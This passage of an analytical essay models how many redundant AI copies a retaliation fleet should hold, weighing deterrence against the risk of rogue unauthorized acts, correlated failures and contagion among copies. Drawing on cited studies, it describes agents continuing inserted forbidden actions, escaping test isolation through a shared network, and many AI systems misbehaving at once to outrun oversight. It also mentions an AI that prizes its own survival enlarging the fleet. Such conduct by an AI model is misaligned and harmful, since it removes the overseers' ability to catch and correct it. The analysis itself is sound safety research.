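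Moore and Shannon's relays could approach perfect reliability, while the best fleet in the running example still loses 1.9% of B. The relays can do better because they can be wired in series, where all of them have to close before current flows, which protects against closed failures. This is equivalent to requiring several copies to agree, and a fleet in which any copy can act alone lacks that protection. Pham recounts a proof by Barlow and Proschan (1965) that parallel groups of relays in series have no best size, because making the groups longer and more numerous can bring reliability arbitrarily close to one. Pham (1992), in *Optimal design of parallel-series systems with competing failure modes*, found that unequal costs don't restore a best size. For a fixed number of components, the best wiring also depends on how often they fail. *Characterization of locally most split reliable graphs*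 (2025) cites a proof that, with few exceptions, no single network is the most reliable at every failure probability.

### Repeated acts and running costs

The loss function counts B once, however many copies go rogue in the year. If each unauthorized act caused its own harm of B, the second term would be BNr, and the best number of copies in the running example would fall from 17 to 16. It would stay at 10 if A were a tenth of B, and at 4 if A were a hundredth of B. The correction is small because two or more of 17 independent copies go rogue in the same year only about once in 7,400 years. It could be much larger if copies fail together.

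*Optimisation of parallel systems subject to two modes of failure* (1993) instead chooses the number of parallel components based on cost. It assumes that someone repairs the system after every failure and that repairs tend to take longer each time. Those assumptions might suit a fleet whose unauthorized acts were contained intrusions into a computer network, but not one whose first mistake could start a war, because there may be no system left to repair.

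L(N) also leaves out the cost of running the copies. If each copy cost as much per year as the rogue risk it adds, Br, the best number would fall from 17 to 15. Copies probably cost little compared with stakes of this size, so the true correction should be smaller.

### Whose losses A and B measure

A and B reflect how much someone minds each outcome, so no experiment can determine them. The table below gives the expected loss, as a share of B, for each of four fleets under three values of A.

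| Copies | A = B | A = B/10 | A = B/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 0.64% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.02% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.69% |

Seventeen copies do fairly well in the first two columns. In the last column, 17 copies are worse than no fleet, and 10 are slightly worse. A designer unsure whether A equals B or a tenth of B can choose a number between 10 and 17 without much regret. A designer who thinks A might be a hundredth of B has a harder choice, because four copies would be badly inadequate if the first designer were right.

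The best number of copies also depends on whose losses count. An unauthorized act may mostly hurt people in other countries, while the owner of the fleet bears the loss from an unanswered attack. An owner who gives little weight to foreigners will set B low and build more copies than those foreigners would accept. An AI system that chose its own fleet size and put a very high value on its own survival would also build more than they would accept, because that would raise A.

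A designer could set a ceiling on U instead of naming the weights. A ceiling of 0.5% a year allows five copies. But this choice still implies a judgment about A and B, because five copies are best only if an unauthorized act is between about 51 and 72 times as bad as A.

### What retaliation is worth after an attack

A should include only the damage that retaliation would prevent, multiplied by the chance of attack. It is easy to overestimate A by counting all the damage an attack would do, most of which happens whether or not anyone retaliates. A retaliatory strike that destroyed the attacker's remaining weapons before it could use them might prevent a great deal of damage. One aimed at the attacker's cities or economy might prevent none and kill many people who had no say in the attack.

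An owner who values punishment for its own sake could still give A a positive value. Otherwise, retaliation that prevents no further harm is useful only as a threat, and that threat has already failed by the time a copy retaliates. If the chance of attack is also fixed, A is at most zero, and the best number of copies under the rule is zero, however reliable they are. The only reason to build the fleet would be to prevent attacks.

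## How does the answer change when the adversary reacts?

If the purpose of the fleet is to prevent attacks, the chance of attack can no longer be fixed, and the attacker needs a choice. Suppose that attacking brings it a gain of G, and that retaliation, if it comes, costs it D. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010) describe deterrence in *Remembrance of Things Past* as this kind of comparison, in which an adversary weighs the expected value of acting against that of holding back. An attack is worth G − R × D to the attacker on average. If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters when:

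R > G/D

### The smallest fleet that deters

Putting the formula for R into this condition and solving for N gives the number of copies needed:

N > ln(1 − G/D) / ln(1 − s)

| G/D | Fewest copies that deter | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 13 | 99% | 1.3% |

Even a single copy, with its 30% chance of retaliating, deters any attacker whose gain (G) is less than 30% of its possible loss (D). If G is as large as D, no fleet is big enough to deter the attacker.

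The attacker's behaviour changes abruptly at a certain fleet size. When G/D is 0.9, it attacks a fleet of six, which would retaliate 88% of the time, but not a fleet of seven. An eighth copy raises R to 94% and adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly rogue risk, but it prevents no attacks because seven copies already deter the attacker. A fleet of 17, the best size against a fixed threat when A equals B, would prevent no more attacks than a fleet of seven, but its rogue risk would be 1.7% a year instead of 0.7%.

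Extra copies can even make an attack more attractive, because an opponent that holds back still risks being hit by a rogue copy. If every unauthorized act hits this opponent and does it damage D, and if attacking would remove the danger, then waiting a year brings an expected loss of U × D rather than zero. Deterrence then requires R − U > G/D. In the running example, R − U peaks at 0.981 with 17 copies, so no fleet deters an opponent with G/D at 0.99. Over ten years the rogue risk is much larger, and the peak falls to 0.877 with ten copies. An opponent that thinks that far ahead would attack at a G/D of 0.9, whatever the size of the fleet. This is an extreme case, since some unauthorized acts would hit somebody else or do less damage, but it quantifies Lindsay's point that a threat has to contain an assurance.

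### Why a designer would still want a margin

A designer who knew G/D and s would build the smallest fleet that deters the attacker. But both are hard to know, because G and D depend on what the attacker values, and s depends partly on weapons the attacker keeps secret. If s is 0.2 instead of 0.3, seven copies retaliate only 79% of the time, and deterring an attacker with G/D at 0.9 takes eleven copies.

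The two possible mistakes also do very different amounts of harm. Having one copy too few lets an attack happen, while having one too many adds 0.1 percentage points a year to U. Suppose the designer thinks that G/D is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. Going from seven copies to 13 removes a one-in-three chance that the opponent finds an attack worthwhile, but over ten years it raises the chance of an unauthorized act from 6.8% to 12.2%. The six extra copies are worth having over that period unless an unauthorized act is more than about six times as bad as an attack.

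With enough uncertainty about the opponent, the trade-off is smooth again, as it was with a fixed threat. Suppose G/D changes from year to year and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The opponent attacks when G/D exceeds R, which has probability 1 − R, or (1 − s)^N. The expected loss has the same form as before, except that A is now the whole harm of being attacked in a year. If that harm equals B, the best N is again 17. A designer this uncertain about the opponent therefore does best with a fleet more than twice as large as would be enough against an opponent known to have a G/D of 0.9.

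The attacker decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of R. An overconfident attacker that believes s is 0.2 will attack seven copies even if s is really 0.3. The owner can add copies until even the attacker's low estimate of R is high enough to deter an attack, or try to correct the estimate. Correcting it avoids the added risk of a rogue copy, but evidence of how the copies survive may also help the attacker find them.

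### When the attacker chooses its targets

So far we have assumed that each copy's chance of surviving doesn't depend on how many other copies there are. That assumption suits a hazard like a storm, which isn't targeted. But an opponent with a limited number of weapons can aim more of them at each copy when the fleet is small.

Suppose the attacker has 20 shots, and each can target only one copy, which it destroys with probability 0.8. A copy that survives always retaliates. If the copies are identical and the attacker knows where they are, its best strategy is to spread its shots as evenly as it can.

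| Copies | Shots at each | Chance that a given copy survives | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% | 34% |
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 99% |

The survival probability s now depends on N. Doubling the fleet from 10 copies to 20 makes each copy five times as likely to survive. At 21 copies, the attacker has too few shots to target every copy, so at least one escapes attack and retaliation is certain. The smallest fleet that deters rises from 2 copies to 11 at a G/D of 0.5, from 7 to 15 at 0.9, and from 13 to 21 at 0.99.

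Against an attacker who aims, the sensible choice may be between no fleet and a fairly large one. Four copies would retaliate only about 0.13% of the time and would produce a rogue copy in 0.4% of years. A designer who followed the rule for a fixed threat would build no copies. But with A equal to B, 21 copies would cut the expected loss from 100% of B to 2.1% of B.

The attacker can also add more shots. With 40 of them, a fleet of 20 copies retaliates only 56% of the time, and the owner needs 41 copies to be sure that one escapes. The yearly rogue risk is then about 4%. In this example, each shot the attacker adds gives the owner a reason to add another copy, which raises the yearly risk by another 0.1 percentage points, unless a decoy or something else harmless absorbs the shot.

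Payne (2013) makes a related argument about submarines in *Minimum Deterrence*. If the United States relied on a few submarines at sea, he writes, opponents would have more reason to spend money on finding them, and success would give them enormous leverage. A small fleet would then attract more shots than a large one.

A simulation of an attack on American missile silos shows how real numbers behave. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp ran four kinds of Russian attack on 400 silos, 10,000 times each, and assumed that no Russian missile malfunctioned. One warhead per silo left about 205 missiles. An attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles, which put three or four warheads on each silo, still left about 102. If every warhead had been as effective as those in the smallest attack, and independent of the rest, only about 42 would have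 survived. (The later warheads were probably less accurate, so an attacker's extra shots can be worth less than its first ones.)

Montoya and Kemp use these results against "launch under attack", the American option of firing the silo missiles before the incoming warheads land. They argue that it adds nothing to deterrence, because enough missiles would survive a genuine attack and the United States would retaliate anyway. It makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. The policy therefore has the same defect as a copy beyond the threshold, even though it adds no weapons.

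### Two fleets facing each other

The opponent may have a fleet of its own. If each side fields 17 copies, each as likely to go rogue as in the running example, the chance that at least one of the 34 commits an unauthorized act is about 3.3% a year. With seven copies on each side, it would be 1.4%.

Each owner has reason to build more copies than would be best for both sides. In the earlier case of a fixed threat with A equal to B, suppose that an unauthorized act harms each side by B. An owner that counts only its own harm builds 17 copies. Counting the harm to both sides doubles the expected harm from each extra copy, and the best number falls to 15. Each side imposes what economists call an externality on the other, meaning a harm from a decision in which the other had no part.

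The externality is small in this case. Going from 17 copies a side to 15 cuts the combined yearly rogue risk from 3.3% to 3.0%, and the two sides' total loss by about 4%. Counting the harm to both sides doubles the harm from an unauthorized act, but the optimal number of copies depends on the logarithm of that harm, so it changes little. If an unauthorized act did ten times as much harm to the other side as to the copy's owner, the joint optimum would be ten copies each, while both owners would still choose 17.

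An agreement to cut copies would help both sides, but neither gains by cutting alone. An owner that goes from 17 copies to 15 raises its own expected loss by about 0.0005 of B and lowers the other side's by about 0.002. It would do so only if the other side made a similar cut, and it would need a way to check that the other side had deleted its copies.

A second fleet may also change r, the probability that a given copy goes rogue. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who both understood their situation could still see a small chance of surprise attack grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. A simple version for the fleets would raise each copy's r by 1% of the probability that at least one opposing copy goes rogue, because copies that expect trouble are quicker to see it. With 17 copies a side,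 the combined yearly risk rises from 3.3% to 4.0%. With 50 a side, r almost doubles. The 1% is invented, but any such link makes large fleets more dangerous than they would be if copies went rogue independently.

### How many nuclear weapons are enough?

Nuclear strategists have argued over the smallest sufficient force since the 1950s. In *The End of Overkill?*, Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) trace one side to the US Navy's doctrine of finite deterrence. Admiral Arleigh Burke and his colleagues wanted the fewest weapons that could guarantee a survivable second strike, carried by submarines that the Soviets could hardly find. This doctrine made the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles look wasteful. The Air Force answered with a doctrine of destroying Soviet forces while sparing cities, which needed far more weapons. Friedman and his co-authors think both services were partly defending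 their budgets, which is a reason to be careful with either side's estimate of how many weapons are enough.

The best-known recent proposal for minimum deterrence is an arsenal of 311 missiles and bombers, made up of 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, 192 missiles on submarines (24 on each of eight boats) and 19 B-2 bombers. Forsyth and Schaub taught at US Air Force schools and Saltzman was a serving colonel when they proposed it. *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010), their reply to objections, sets out the proposal's assumptions: a state doesn't have to be able to win a nuclear war to deter one, a mix of land, sea and air forces is worth keeping, and nuclear weapons get their political effect from their destructive power, whatever their targets are.

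They then tested the force against a surprise attack that left the United States with half its weapons, counting any that were unreliable or failed to get through as lost. More than 150 would still get through in retaliation, and they doubted that any leader would risk that. Here s is 0.5, so seven independent weapons are enough for a 99% chance that at least one does, and the other 304 must serve some other purpose. They wrote that in theory the smallest number is two, "one that an adversary might be able to take out" and one that it knows it cannot. In the running example the attacker may well destroy both copies, so two deter only if G/D is below 0.51.

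Most of the gap between seven and 311 comes from the size of the punishment. In the fleet, a single surviving copy inflicts the full loss D, whereas one warhead destroys only one target. Forsyth and colleagues favoured "proportional deterrence", under which surviving weapons should be able to do about as much damage as the attacker could hope to gain. For France during the Cold War, that meant being able to hit 100 to 150 Soviet cities. If each surviving copy could inflict only a fifth of G, the expected punishment would exceed the gain only with at least 17 copies, since 17 × 0.3 is just over five. Expected damage would then grow linearly with the number of copies, so the sharp threshold depends on one surviving copy being enough to inflict the full loss.

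In *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter*, Payne (2016), who heads the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, disputes the assumption that threatening cities is enough. He notes that American planners expected Soviet leaders to value their military forces and means of control above their cities. Those targets were numerous and often well protected, so threatening them took many more weapons. The United States also promises to defend more than 30 allies, and an opponent may not believe that it would risk its own cities for theirs. In the model, these objections imply a lower D or R. More generally, Payne argues that nobody knows how many weapons are enough and that the number changes with the opponent and the moment, so a prudent state should hedge with a larger and more varied force. He admits that both his approach and the one he criticizes involve speculation.

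This argument for a margin is strongest if extra weapons carry little risk. Payne argued in 2013 that they do, because the United States had five nuclear weapons accidents in each of 1950, 1964 and 1982, with roughly 300, 29,000 and 23,000 weapons. The comparison does show that something besides the number of weapons affected the number of accidents. But the rate per weapon fell almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 1964, which could mean that r fell as N rose. It doesn't show that adding weapons at a given level of safety is harmless, and an accident is not an unauthorized launch. Payne's better argument is that a small force may depend more on early warning to survive, and so be more likely to launch on a false alarm. If r rises as N falls, the smallest sufficient fleet may not be the safest.

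Friedman and colleagues reply to the hedge that no adversary can destroy all American submarines, and that the United States would have time to adjust if that changed. By this reasoning, it doesn't need to keep a margin now that it could build later. The argument is stronger for software, since starting a copy takes much less time than building a submarine. But waiting works only if the owner notices that s is falling before the attacker acts on it, and adding copies during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

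Lowther and Hustus warn in *Don't Toss the Bomb* that deterrence becomes a "non-linear problem" as arsenals shrink. Their warning fits the small fleet in the targeting example, where going from 20 copies to ten cuts R from 99% to 34%. But halving a force of several thousand weapons may barely change R, so their warning doesn't establish how small a force must be before further cuts sharply reduce R.

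In 2010 Forsyth and colleagues cited China, which they credited with about 400 weapons, as a power that found a small arsenal sufficient, though they thought missile defences might change that. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings November 2023* (2024) describes a massive expansion by both Russia and China that began well before the current American modernization. China's growth weakens the claim that new nuclear powers settle for small forces, but it doesn't show that the smaller Chinese arsenal had failed to deter anyone.

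### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980) argued that retaliation need not be close to certain, although both sides of the nuclear dispute tend to picture it that way. A threat of certain all-out war over a minor provocation is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. It is easier to believe a threat to start something that might get out of control, since the threatener doesn't have to choose the disaster. In Schelling's example, the threat carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, so both sides would most likely escape even if the opponent went ahead. He adds that too much safety can weaken such a threat.

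A low R can therefore be enough for the fleet when D is far larger than G. A 5% chance of retaliation deters anyone whose gain is less than a twentieth of the possible loss, and a single copy provides a 30% chance.

The rogue risk in the running example does not help deter the opponent, because it is the same whatever the opponent does. Schelling's risk works because it rises when the opponent misbehaves and falls when the opponent stops. The rogue risk would help only if copies became more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose that a month-long crisis multiplied r by ten. With 20 copies, the chance of an unauthorized act during that month would rise from about 0.2% to 1.7%. That increase would deter only an opponent that stood to gain less than about 1.5% of D from the crisis, and the owner would face the same extra risk.

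Schelling also distinguished threats that take effect only if the opponent acts from threats that create danger as soon as they are made. His example of the second kind was a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any day until the opponent gave in. An ordinary deterrent threat can be larger than necessary and still work, but the box can be too dangerous to switch on, because it may start the war before the opponent has time to comply. A fleet's retaliation is an ordinary deterrent threat, while the risk that one of its copies goes rogue resembles the box. Unlike with the box, though, nothing the opponent does can end that risk.

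## What changes when copies fail together?

Most of the figures so far assume that copies fail independently, but copies with the same weights, software and sensors often won't. When copies succeed or fail together, both R and U go down. The fleet becomes a worse deterrent and goes rogue less often, but when it does go rogue, many copies may do so at once.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

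Some limits apply however the copies' failures are related. The chance that at least one copy goes rogue can't be smaller than the chance that one particular copy does, which is r. It also can't be larger than all the copies' chances added together, which is N × r. The same reasoning applies to retaliation:

r ≤ U ≤ Nr

s ≤ R ≤ 1

(With three copies or fewer, Ns is below 1 in the running example and replaces 1 as the upper limit on R.)

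For twenty copies, U must lie between 0.1% and 2.0%, and R between 30% and 100%. If the copies fail independently, U is 1.98% and R is 99.92%, both almost at the top of their ranges. Assuming independence is therefore nearly the most pessimistic choice for rogue acts and nearly the most optimistic for retaliation.

The lower limits apply if the copies always act in unison, because twenty such copies are no more likely to act than one. The upper limits apply only if one copy's acting makes another less likely to act. The attacker with 20 shots and 21 targets produced this kind of effect, since hitting twenty copies meant missing the last. Copies that share weights tend to act together, which moves the probabilities towards the lower limits.

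Engineers who multiply failure probabilities can therefore overestimate what redundancy achieves. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes this point about systems of several AI agents, where the error is largest if the agents share a model. The limits above avoid the error but are often too wide to be useful. With 1,000 copies, they allow U to be anything from 0.1% to 100%.

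Bhardwaj and his co-authors met the same difficulty with chains of agents in which every stage has to work. They measure how often stages fail together, then calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the reliability they could guarantee from 0.25 to 0.41.

### One event that disables every copy

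Suppose that an attack includes some event that disables the whole fleet with probability c. It might be a software exploit that works on every copy, or the loss of a network that they all need to reach their targets. If s now means a copy's chance of retaliating when this event doesn't happen, then:

R = (1 − c)[1 − (1 − s)^N]

The second factor approaches one as copies are added, but the first doesn't change. With c at 0.1, twenty copies retaliate 89.9% of the time and no number of copies reaches 90%, so some opponents become impossible to deter.

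| G/D | Fewest copies that deter, c = 0 | Fewest copies that deter, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.89 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 7 | none |
| 0.99 | 13 | none |

An owner who sees deterrence failing may add copies. This works in the first three rows, but in the last two it only increases the risk of a rogue copy, and the owner has to reduce c instead.

Against a fixed threat with A equal to B, the shared event lowers the best number of copies only from 17 to 16 but raises the expected loss from 1.9% of B to 11.9%. An extra copy doesn't help in the tenth of attacks that disable every copy, and it helps almost as much as before in the rest. A designer who ignored the shared event could therefore choose nearly the right number of copies but badly overestimate how well the fleet would work.

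A value of 0.1 for c may be too low. If a shared event caused nine-tenths of each copy's 70% chance of failure, c would be 0.63, and twenty copies would retaliate 37% of the time, compared with 30% for one copy.

Ordinary testing can miss c entirely. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) distinguishes measures that assume an adversary attacks each model separately from measures that assume it attacks them all with a single input. A designer who estimates s by attacking copies one at a time learns how often each copy fails, but not whether the same attack would have made the others fail too.

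The attacker can also choose which kind of attack to prepare. Twenty shots could never prevent retaliation by 21 well-separated copies, but a software exploit that works on one copy may work on all of them, and it takes no more effort to use against 200 copies than against two. Adding copies makes a physical attack less promising, which gives the attacker more reason to look for an exploit, so c may rise as the fleet grows.

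### A shared cause of rogue acts

A shared cause has the opposite effect on U. Let β be the part of each copy's rogue probability that comes from a cause common to all copies. The shared cause then strikes with probability βr and makes every copy go rogue. In other years, each copy can still go rogue for its own reasons, with a private probability q chosen so that its total remains r:

U = 1 − (1 − βr)(1 − q)^N, where q = (1 − β)r / (1 − βr)

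Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for redundant safety equipment, for example in nuclear power plants. For twenty copies with r at 0.001, it gives the following results.

| β | U | Average number of rogue copies when any go rogue | Chance that all 20 go rogue in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98% | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1.05% | 1.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 0.29% | 6.9 | 0.09% |
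| 1 | 0.10% | 20 | 0.10% |

At a β of 0.9, U is about a seventh of its independent value. But each copy is as likely to go rogue as before, so the expected number of rogue copies per year is still 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. In years when any copy goes rogue, about seven do on average, but a single copy goes rogue in 69% of those years and all twenty do in 31%.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the beta-factor model to three AI agents that read chemical safety pages and decided answers by majority vote. In one version of the calculation, raising the shared fraction from zero to one increased the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect was small because the agents were built on three different AI models. The beta-factor model caps the shared part at the failure probability of the best agent, which made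 no mistakes in 90 test runs. A fleet of identical copies would not have such a low cap, because no copy is more reliable than the others.

Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, at least one of twenty independent agents wrongly acts 97% of the time. If nine-tenths of the variance in their estimates came from an error they all shared, that figure would fall to roughly a third, because the most optimistic agent would no longer be far more optimistic than the others.

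Copies with shared errors learn less from one another. In the earlier calculation, silence from nineteen other copies divided the odds of a real attack by about 860. If all of r came from misjudgment and β were 0.9, it would divide them by only about 88. A false alarm would usually affect every copy, so silence from the others would be evidence against a false alarm as well as against a real attack. Agreement among the copies would also be a poor guide. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all respond the same way to an unusual input, and that their consensus then makes the answer look reliable.

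### When twenty rogue copies are worse than one

Whether a designer should welcome a high β depends on how harm grows with the number of rogue copies. So far, the loss function has counted B once, however many copies go rogue. This is reasonable if the first unauthorized act starts a war that nobody can stop, since the other nineteen copies would add little harm.

Other kinds of retaliation have no such limit. If each rogue copy broke into a different company's network, twenty copies might do twenty times the harm of one. Harm could also grow faster than the number of copies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers have a chance to tighten their controls when AI systems misbehave one at a time, but many systems that misbehave at once may succeed before anyone can respond.

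The table compares three rules for twenty copies. Under each rule, one rogue copy does harm B. The last two columns give the best fleet size when A equals B and the copies' survival is independent.

| How harm grows | Expected yearly harm, β = 0 | Expected yearly harm, β = 0.9 | Best N, β = 0 | Best N, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturates at one act | 2.0% of B | 0.29% of B | 17 | 23 |
| In proportion to the number of rogue copies | 2.0% of B | 2.0% of B | 16 | 16 |
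| With the square of that number | 2.0% of B | 36% of B | 16 | 9 |

When copies fail independently, the three rules give nearly the same answer, because two copies hardly ever go rogue in the same year. A designer who assumes independence can therefore ignore how harm grows. With a large shared part, the fleet should have either 23 copies or nine, depending on how harm grows.

Under saturating harm, adding copies doesn't increase the risk from the shared cause. The first copy brings a risk of 0.1% a year, but each later copy adds only about 0.01%, so a designer who has accepted one copy may as well have many. This can justify a fleet even when a single copy isn't worth having. With A at 1/500 of B, the best number of copies was zero when failures were independent. With β at 0.9, five copies are better than none, although one is still worse than none.

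Harm can also jump at a threshold instead of growing with the square. For example, defenders might be able to contain up to five rogue copies at a time but be overwhelmed by six. Twenty independent copies would overwhelm them about once in 26 trillion years, but with a β of 0.9, all twenty would go rogue together about once in 1,100 years.

Clymer and colleagues give a further reason to distrust the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which they call a naive model of the risk from many AI systems. Developers who catch a failed attempt will react to it, perhaps by withdrawing every similar system. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before one is caught. If attempts come one at a time and each either succeeds or is caught, the chance that a success comes first is:

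P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

For the fleet, suppose r counts attempts instead of completed acts, and the owner catches four attempts in five and withdraws all the copies after catching one. If the copies are independent, one incident in five does harm, which comes to about 0.4% a year for a fleet of twenty. If all twenty copies try at the same moment, at least one gets through 99% of the time, and withdrawing the fleet afterwards is too late. At a β of 0.9, an incident is about seven times less likely than with independent copies, but harm is only about three times less likely, at 0.13% a year, because 44% of incidents do harm instead of 20%. The owner of a highly correlated fleet would therefore get fewer warnings, and a smaller share of them would be harmless.

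### Not knowing r has the same effect as a shared cause

Copies can be statistically linked even if no event affects two of them at once, because every copy has the same r, which the owner may not know. If one copy turns out to be less safe than the owner thought, the others probably are too.

A Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability, can describe such uncertainty. Beta(0.1, 99.9) has a mean of 0.001, the same as the running example, but it is extremely lopsided. Under it, r has a 50% chance of being below about six in a million and about a one-in-six chance of being above 0.001. This might suit a designer who thinks the copies are probably very safe but could have a serious flaw that testing missed.

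| Copies | U if r is known to be 0.001 | U under the Beta belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |

Both columns have the same expected number of rogue copies, one a year in a fleet of 1,000. But under the Beta belief, the rogue copies are concentrated in the cases where r is high, and in most cases there are none.

The gap comes from the shape of (1 − r)^N, the chance that no copy goes rogue. As r rises from zero, this chance falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so its average over many possible values of r is higher than its value at the average r. Tunctürk and colleagues note that, for the same reason, putting a single failure rate into such a formula slightly understates the expected reliability over repeated tasks.

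Because the formula treats copies and years alike, the lower line of the table also describes twenty copies kept for fifty years. Their chance of at least one unauthorized act is 63% if r is known and constant, and 21% under the Beta belief. The 21% averages over a large chance that r is tiny and a small chance that r is high enough to make an unauthorized act almost inevitable, so the drop does not mean the copies are safer.

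When the owner is unsure of r, each copy's behavior is evidence about the others. Under the Beta belief, one rogue copy in the first year raises the estimate of r ninefold, to about 0.9%, and raises the chance of another unauthorized act by a fleet of twenty in the following year from 1.8% to about 16%. Fifty quiet years would cut the estimate to less than a tenth of its starting value. If r were known to be 0.001, an incident in one copy would not change the estimated risk from the other nineteen. An owner who is unsure of r should therefore be ready to shrink or withdraw the fleet after a single incident, even a harmless one.

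The uncertainty makes little difference to how many copies to start with. When A equals B and harm saturates, the best number under the Beta belief is still 17.

Tests on pairs of copies, however many, can also fail to distinguish a shared cause from an uncertain r. With β at 0.9, the probability that any two copies both go rogue in a year is 0.0009. A suitably chosen Beta distribution matches both that figure and the r of 0.001, but gives twenty copies a U of 0.14% instead of 0.29%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that if the assumed form of dependence is wrong, collecting more data can narrow an estimate around the wrong value.

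### Contagion

In the beta-factor model, copies go rogue together because the same thing happens to all of them. Copies could also influence one another. For example, a copy that wrongly concludes that a war has begun might warn the others, and some might believe it.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, compare this to an epidemic. An agent occasionally invents a forbidden strategy by itself, other agents pick it up from messages or shared files, and some of them later correct themselves. They developed the comparison after incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. It separates the probability that an agent starts something forbidden from the probability that it joins in, which r has so far combined. An agent might almost never start something forbidden and still readily join in when another agent presents it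 as work in progress.

A branching process, the mathematics of family trees, shows what follows. Let r count only the copies that go rogue unprompted, and let each rogue copy recruit m others on average. The first copy recruits m, those recruit m² between them, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total is:

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

When m is 0.5, one rogue copy leads to an average of two, including the first. When m is 0.9, the formula gives ten, though a small fleet would run out of copies to recruit before reaching that average. When m exceeds 1, the sum has no limit, and the process stops only if it dies out early by chance or has reached most of the fleet.

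Contagion doesn't change how often rogue acts start. Twenty copies still have a U of 2.0%, because one copy must go rogue unprompted before it can recruit others. Rogue acts therefore start as often as when copies fail independently, but can involve as many copies as a common-cause failure. A large shared part made rogue acts rarer, whereas contagion has no such benefit. A valid warning can also spread from copy to copy, but this adds little to R, because retaliation requires only one surviving copy to act.

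Adding copies can also raise m. Suppose a rogue copy contacts every other copy and persuades each with probability 0.05. Then m is 0.5 in a fleet of 11, 1 in a fleet of 21, and 2 in a fleet of 41. With 41 copies, at least one goes rogue unprompted in about 4% of years, and in roughly four-fifths of those cases most of the fleet follows. A mass unauthorized act would then occur about once every thirty years, compared with once in 1,100 years for the shared cause with β at 0.9. The formulas for independent copies have no threshold like the one at m = 1, and a designer who grew the fleet gradually could cross it without noticing any change in how single copies behave.

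In practice, the threshold isn't sharp. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated false claims spreading among 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents repeated the claim. Outbreaks occurred in about 5% of runs when their equivalent of m was 0.64, 20% when it was 1.2 and 58% when it was 2.4. A fleet slightly below the threshold can therefore still have an outbreak, and one slightly above it will often avoid one.

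More links between agents raise m only if each link carries a fixed amount of influence. Niu and colleagues show that if every agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, adding contacts doesn't change the threshold. Which case applies to the fleet depends on how its copies communicate. A copy that can broadcast a message to all the others as easily as to one is closer to the fixed-influence case.

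Cutting every link would prevent contagion, but it would also stop agents from correcting each other's mistakes. In another calculation by Niu and colleagues, each agent is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours to improve. To be right 90% of the time, it needs at least 16 neighbours. If agents are gullible enough, any network with that many links per agent is above the threshold for outbreaks, so no design is both that accurate and safe from them. Copies that compared sensor readings before retaliating would face the same conflict, because they could spread false alarms through the messages meant to correct them.

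The size of m in real systems is unknown. Wu and colleagues tested one factor that affects it, which is whether agents will join in a forbidden action. They had a modified model write the beginnings of forbidden actions in 20 scenarios, inserted these into other agents' histories as though the work were already under way, and told the agents to continue. Across four set-ups, the agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with an insertion. They were also more likely to continue a forbidden action than to carry out the same action when asked directly. But the fragments were artificial, and an agent may trust its own history more than a message from another copy. The experiment also ended with the first recipient, so it showed that harmful behaviour can spread from one agent to another, but not that it would keep spreading.

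Niu and colleagues did follow chains, using six instances of grok-4.3 and a planted factual error. About a third of the neighbours exposed to the error adopted it, however many neighbours there were, so the average number recruited directly rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.67 with five. An average above 1 lets an error keep spreading, although a group of six soon runs out of agents to convince. Repeating a false fact is a much smaller step than launching an unauthorized attack, so these numbers may greatly overstate m for the fleet.

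Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues found that a popular tool for testing coding agents placed supposedly separate runs on one network by default. They used that network to pass data from one run to another, and disabling the receiver's network access blocked the transfer. The owner of a fleet spread across several data centres would have to check each one for such paths, because one forgotten connection may be enough to raise m.

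Contagion takes time, unlike a shared cause, so an owner who notices the first rogue copy may be able to isolate it before the others follow. Clymer and colleagues point out that this fails if affected systems behave normally for a while, because many others may already be affected by the time the first one reveals itself.

### Sharing survival, obedience or both

Copies can share survival without sharing obedience, and vice versa. The table shows the four combinations for twenty copies. Shared survival means that one event disables every copy in a tenth of attacks, and shared obedience means a β of 0.9. Losses are given as fractions of B, assuming that A equals B and there is no contagion.

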